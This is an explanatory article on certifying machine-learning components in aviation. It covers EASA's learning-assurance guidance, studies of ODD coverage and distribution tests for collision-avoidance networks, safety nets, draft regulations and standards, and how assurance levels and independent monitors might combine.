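Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side goes back up through tests of each part, the system and the aircraft. For machine learning, EASA adds a second dip, which turns the V into a W. In the first dip, developers specify and collect the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they convert the trained model into the inference model, the version that will run on the aircraft, and verify it again, because the conversion and the new hardware can change its outputs.

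EASA calls the extra work learning assurance. Developers must show, among other things, that:

- the data cover the whole ODD and resemble what the aircraft will meet in service;
- the model's error on new inputs has a quantified limit;
- small changes in the input don't cause unreasonable changes in the output;
- the model meets its requirements, both after training and on the aircraft's computer.

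EASA mostly does not specify what values are acceptable. For instance, it expects applicants to quantify limits on error, but notes in its guidance that the limits from statistical theory are often too loose for large networks. Applicants therefore have to agree on acceptable values with the agency.

EASA has also released a Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and Level 3 systems, which are the most automated. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the draft describes an oversight system for Level 3 that is independent of the AI in both function and technology. This system monitors the AI, can limit or override it, and alerts the operator. The draft adds something close to run-time assurance to a framework that began with data and training.

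### What it takes to cover an ODD

An operational design domain (ODD) is hard to write down, let alone cover. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) notes that the range of a single quantity may be obvious, but its connections with other quantities, especially through the weather, are almost impossible to define in advance. The paper proposes deriving the ODD from recorded data instead.

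Collision avoidance is an easy case because its ODD is a short list of distances, speeds and times. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how completely existing test data covered the ODD for VCAS. They divided each variable into intervals and counted a combination of intervals as covered if it contained at least one data point.

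With 100 intervals of relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 of time and nine previous advisories, there are 55,296,000 combinations. They kept the intruder in level flight and ignored the previous advisory, which left 192,000. Then they removed situations they judged couldn't lead to a conflict. An aircraft that climbs at no more than 3,200 ft/min, or 53 ft/s, can't get within 100 ft of a level intruder in ten seconds if it starts more than about 633 ft away vertically. They also removed every encounter in which the aircraft were already moving apart.

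That left 76,416 combinations, and the data set's 1.97 million rows covered 2,001 of them, or 2.6%. Its makers hadn't designed it for coverage, but it shows that a large number of tests is weak evidence of completeness when the tests resemble one another.

Some of these reductions are hard to accept. Stefani and colleagues treat aircraft that are moving apart as non-critical, but a collision avoidance system can cause a collision in an encounter that would have ended safely. If the ownship is below the intruder and descending, a mistaken climb advisory could take it back up into danger, and a test set without such encounters would never reveal the mistake. Ignoring the previous advisory is also risky, because the right advice depends on it and endless reversals are a known failure of these networks. Most of the reduction comes from ignoring the previous advisory and fixing the intruder's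 vertical speed, which together divide the number of combinations by 288.

Coverage is only a first condition. As Stefani and colleagues stress, a combination counts as covered even if the network gave the wrong advisory for it.

Data can also cover every interval but in the wrong proportions. EASA suggests standard statistical tests, such as the chi-squared test, for comparing the data with the distribution expected in service, but sets no thresholds. In a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found the chi-squared test useless for data sets of this size. It rejected even a variable that followed the expected distribution almost perfectly.

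The reason is that the test asks whether there is any difference at all, and with enough data there always is. Its statistic $\chi^2$ grows in proportion to the number of rows $n$. Dividing by $n$ gives a measure of the size of the difference, called Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2/n}.$$

A tiny difference of $V = 0.01$ adds only 1 to the statistic with 10,000 rows but 197 with 1.97 million. A variable with 100 intervals fails when the statistic reaches about 123.

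Stefani and colleagues therefore use V together with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. The two measures can disagree. For relative altitude in VCAS, V was rated "good" and the divergence a clear "fail", because most of the data lay within 500 ft of the intruder's altitude while the expected distribution extended 2,800 ft above and below it. The researchers chose the grade thresholds themselves and based the expected distributions on expert judgement. Encounter models built from radar data would be a better source for real collision avoidance systems, but learned components elsewhere in the aircraft seldom have anything comparable.

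### How safety nets fit EASA's objectives

Safety nets avoid much of this difficulty. Christensen and colleagues went through EASA's objectives one by one and argue that checking every grid point satisfies many of them at once:

| Objective in Issue 02 | What the developer must provide | What the safety net provides |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A quantified limit on error for new inputs | An error of zero at every grid point |
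| LM-10 | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | A comparison with the table at every grid point |
| LM-12 | Stable behaviour across the whole ODD | A check of every case, including the unusual ones |
| LM-13 | Robust behaviour in adverse conditions | The same check, plus the rejection of inputs outside the grid |
| IMP-11 | Verification of the inference model against its requirements | The same comparison for the installed version |

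The argument works because the table is a complete requirement, which a camera system does not have. Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into two limits, one predicted beforehand and one confirmed afterwards. Christensen and colleagues claim only the second.

This is the researchers' own reading, and EASA hasn't ruled on it. The entries on stability and robustness are the weakest, because the safety net rounds its inputs to grid points. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that this rounding is safe in flight, which the check doesn't provide. The researchers also ran their networks on a workstation, so the installed version would need the full check again on the aircraft's own hardware, which is a small job for HCAS. A difference in arithmetic rounding between the two machines could change the outcome of a near-tie.

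### Rules still in draft

In November 2025, EASA began to turn its guidance into regulation with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. The proposal is a general framework tied to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA (2026) presented NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 together to a conference of aviation authorities in September.

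The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and slides from the same month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report that June, and Ramos Silva and Burke described it as a draft in November.

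The standard's first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that don't change in service. A network that copies the ACAS Xu table would qualify, as would a sign detector. The racing drones' control networks would not, because they learned by trial and error in a simulator, which is called reinforcement learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

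The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles but not detailed objectives like EASA's. The FAA favours starting with low-risk uses and building on experience, and it relies on industry standards where possible. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed when the FAA approves it, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

### Which levels are within reach, and on what evidence?

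Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have applied the conventional process to learned components up to level C for a few applications, such as classifying runway signs. Above that level, they write, standard verification methods are insufficient. For large general-purpose models, such as the language models now used to command some drones, Ramos Silva and Burke report that EASA's draft goes no higher than level D and does not allow the models to contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation.

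Specialists disagree about what kind of evidence could go further. Pai expects that authorities will require numerical targets for learned components as well as assurance levels. The argument for such targets is that a learned component will make errors however carefully its developers work. A team could complete every task in EASA's W-shaped process and still produce a detector that misses one sign in ten, and only a measurement would reveal it. Critics object that a measurement is valid for only one distribution of inputs and becomes impractical for the most severe failures, where it matters most.

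An assurance level for a learned component rests on much less experience than the same level for ordinary code. Airlines have relied on conventional airborne software for decades without anyone measuring its failure rate, and that record is some reason to trust the assurance process. But the process compares code with detailed requirements, which a learned perception system doesn't have, and nobody has shown that careful data management lowers the rate of dangerous errors by any particular amount.

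Ramos Silva and Burke place no trust in the model. In their view, an operational system could rest its safety only on an assured monitor and an assured means of stopping the aircraft. This works well for a geofence, where the monitor needs only a position and a map. Collision avoidance is harder, because a monitor that can distinguish good advisories from bad ones is itself a collision avoidance system. If the aircraft already carries a trusted system, adding a learned one is worthwhile only if it brings some further benefit, such as fewer needless alerts.

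These positions are easier to combine than they seem, because aviation's system development guidelines, ARP4754, already let a component's required level depend on the system's architecture. If a catastrophe requires two independent components to fail, engineers may develop one to level A and the other to level C. A learned component at level C could therefore serve in a function whose failure would be catastrophic, as long as a level A monitor backed it up. This matches the arithmetic of run-time assurance, in which a reliable monitor lets the learned component make dangerous errors far more often than the whole system may fail. In both cases the two must be independent, so a monitor that shares a sensor with the network wouldn't qualify the network for level C.
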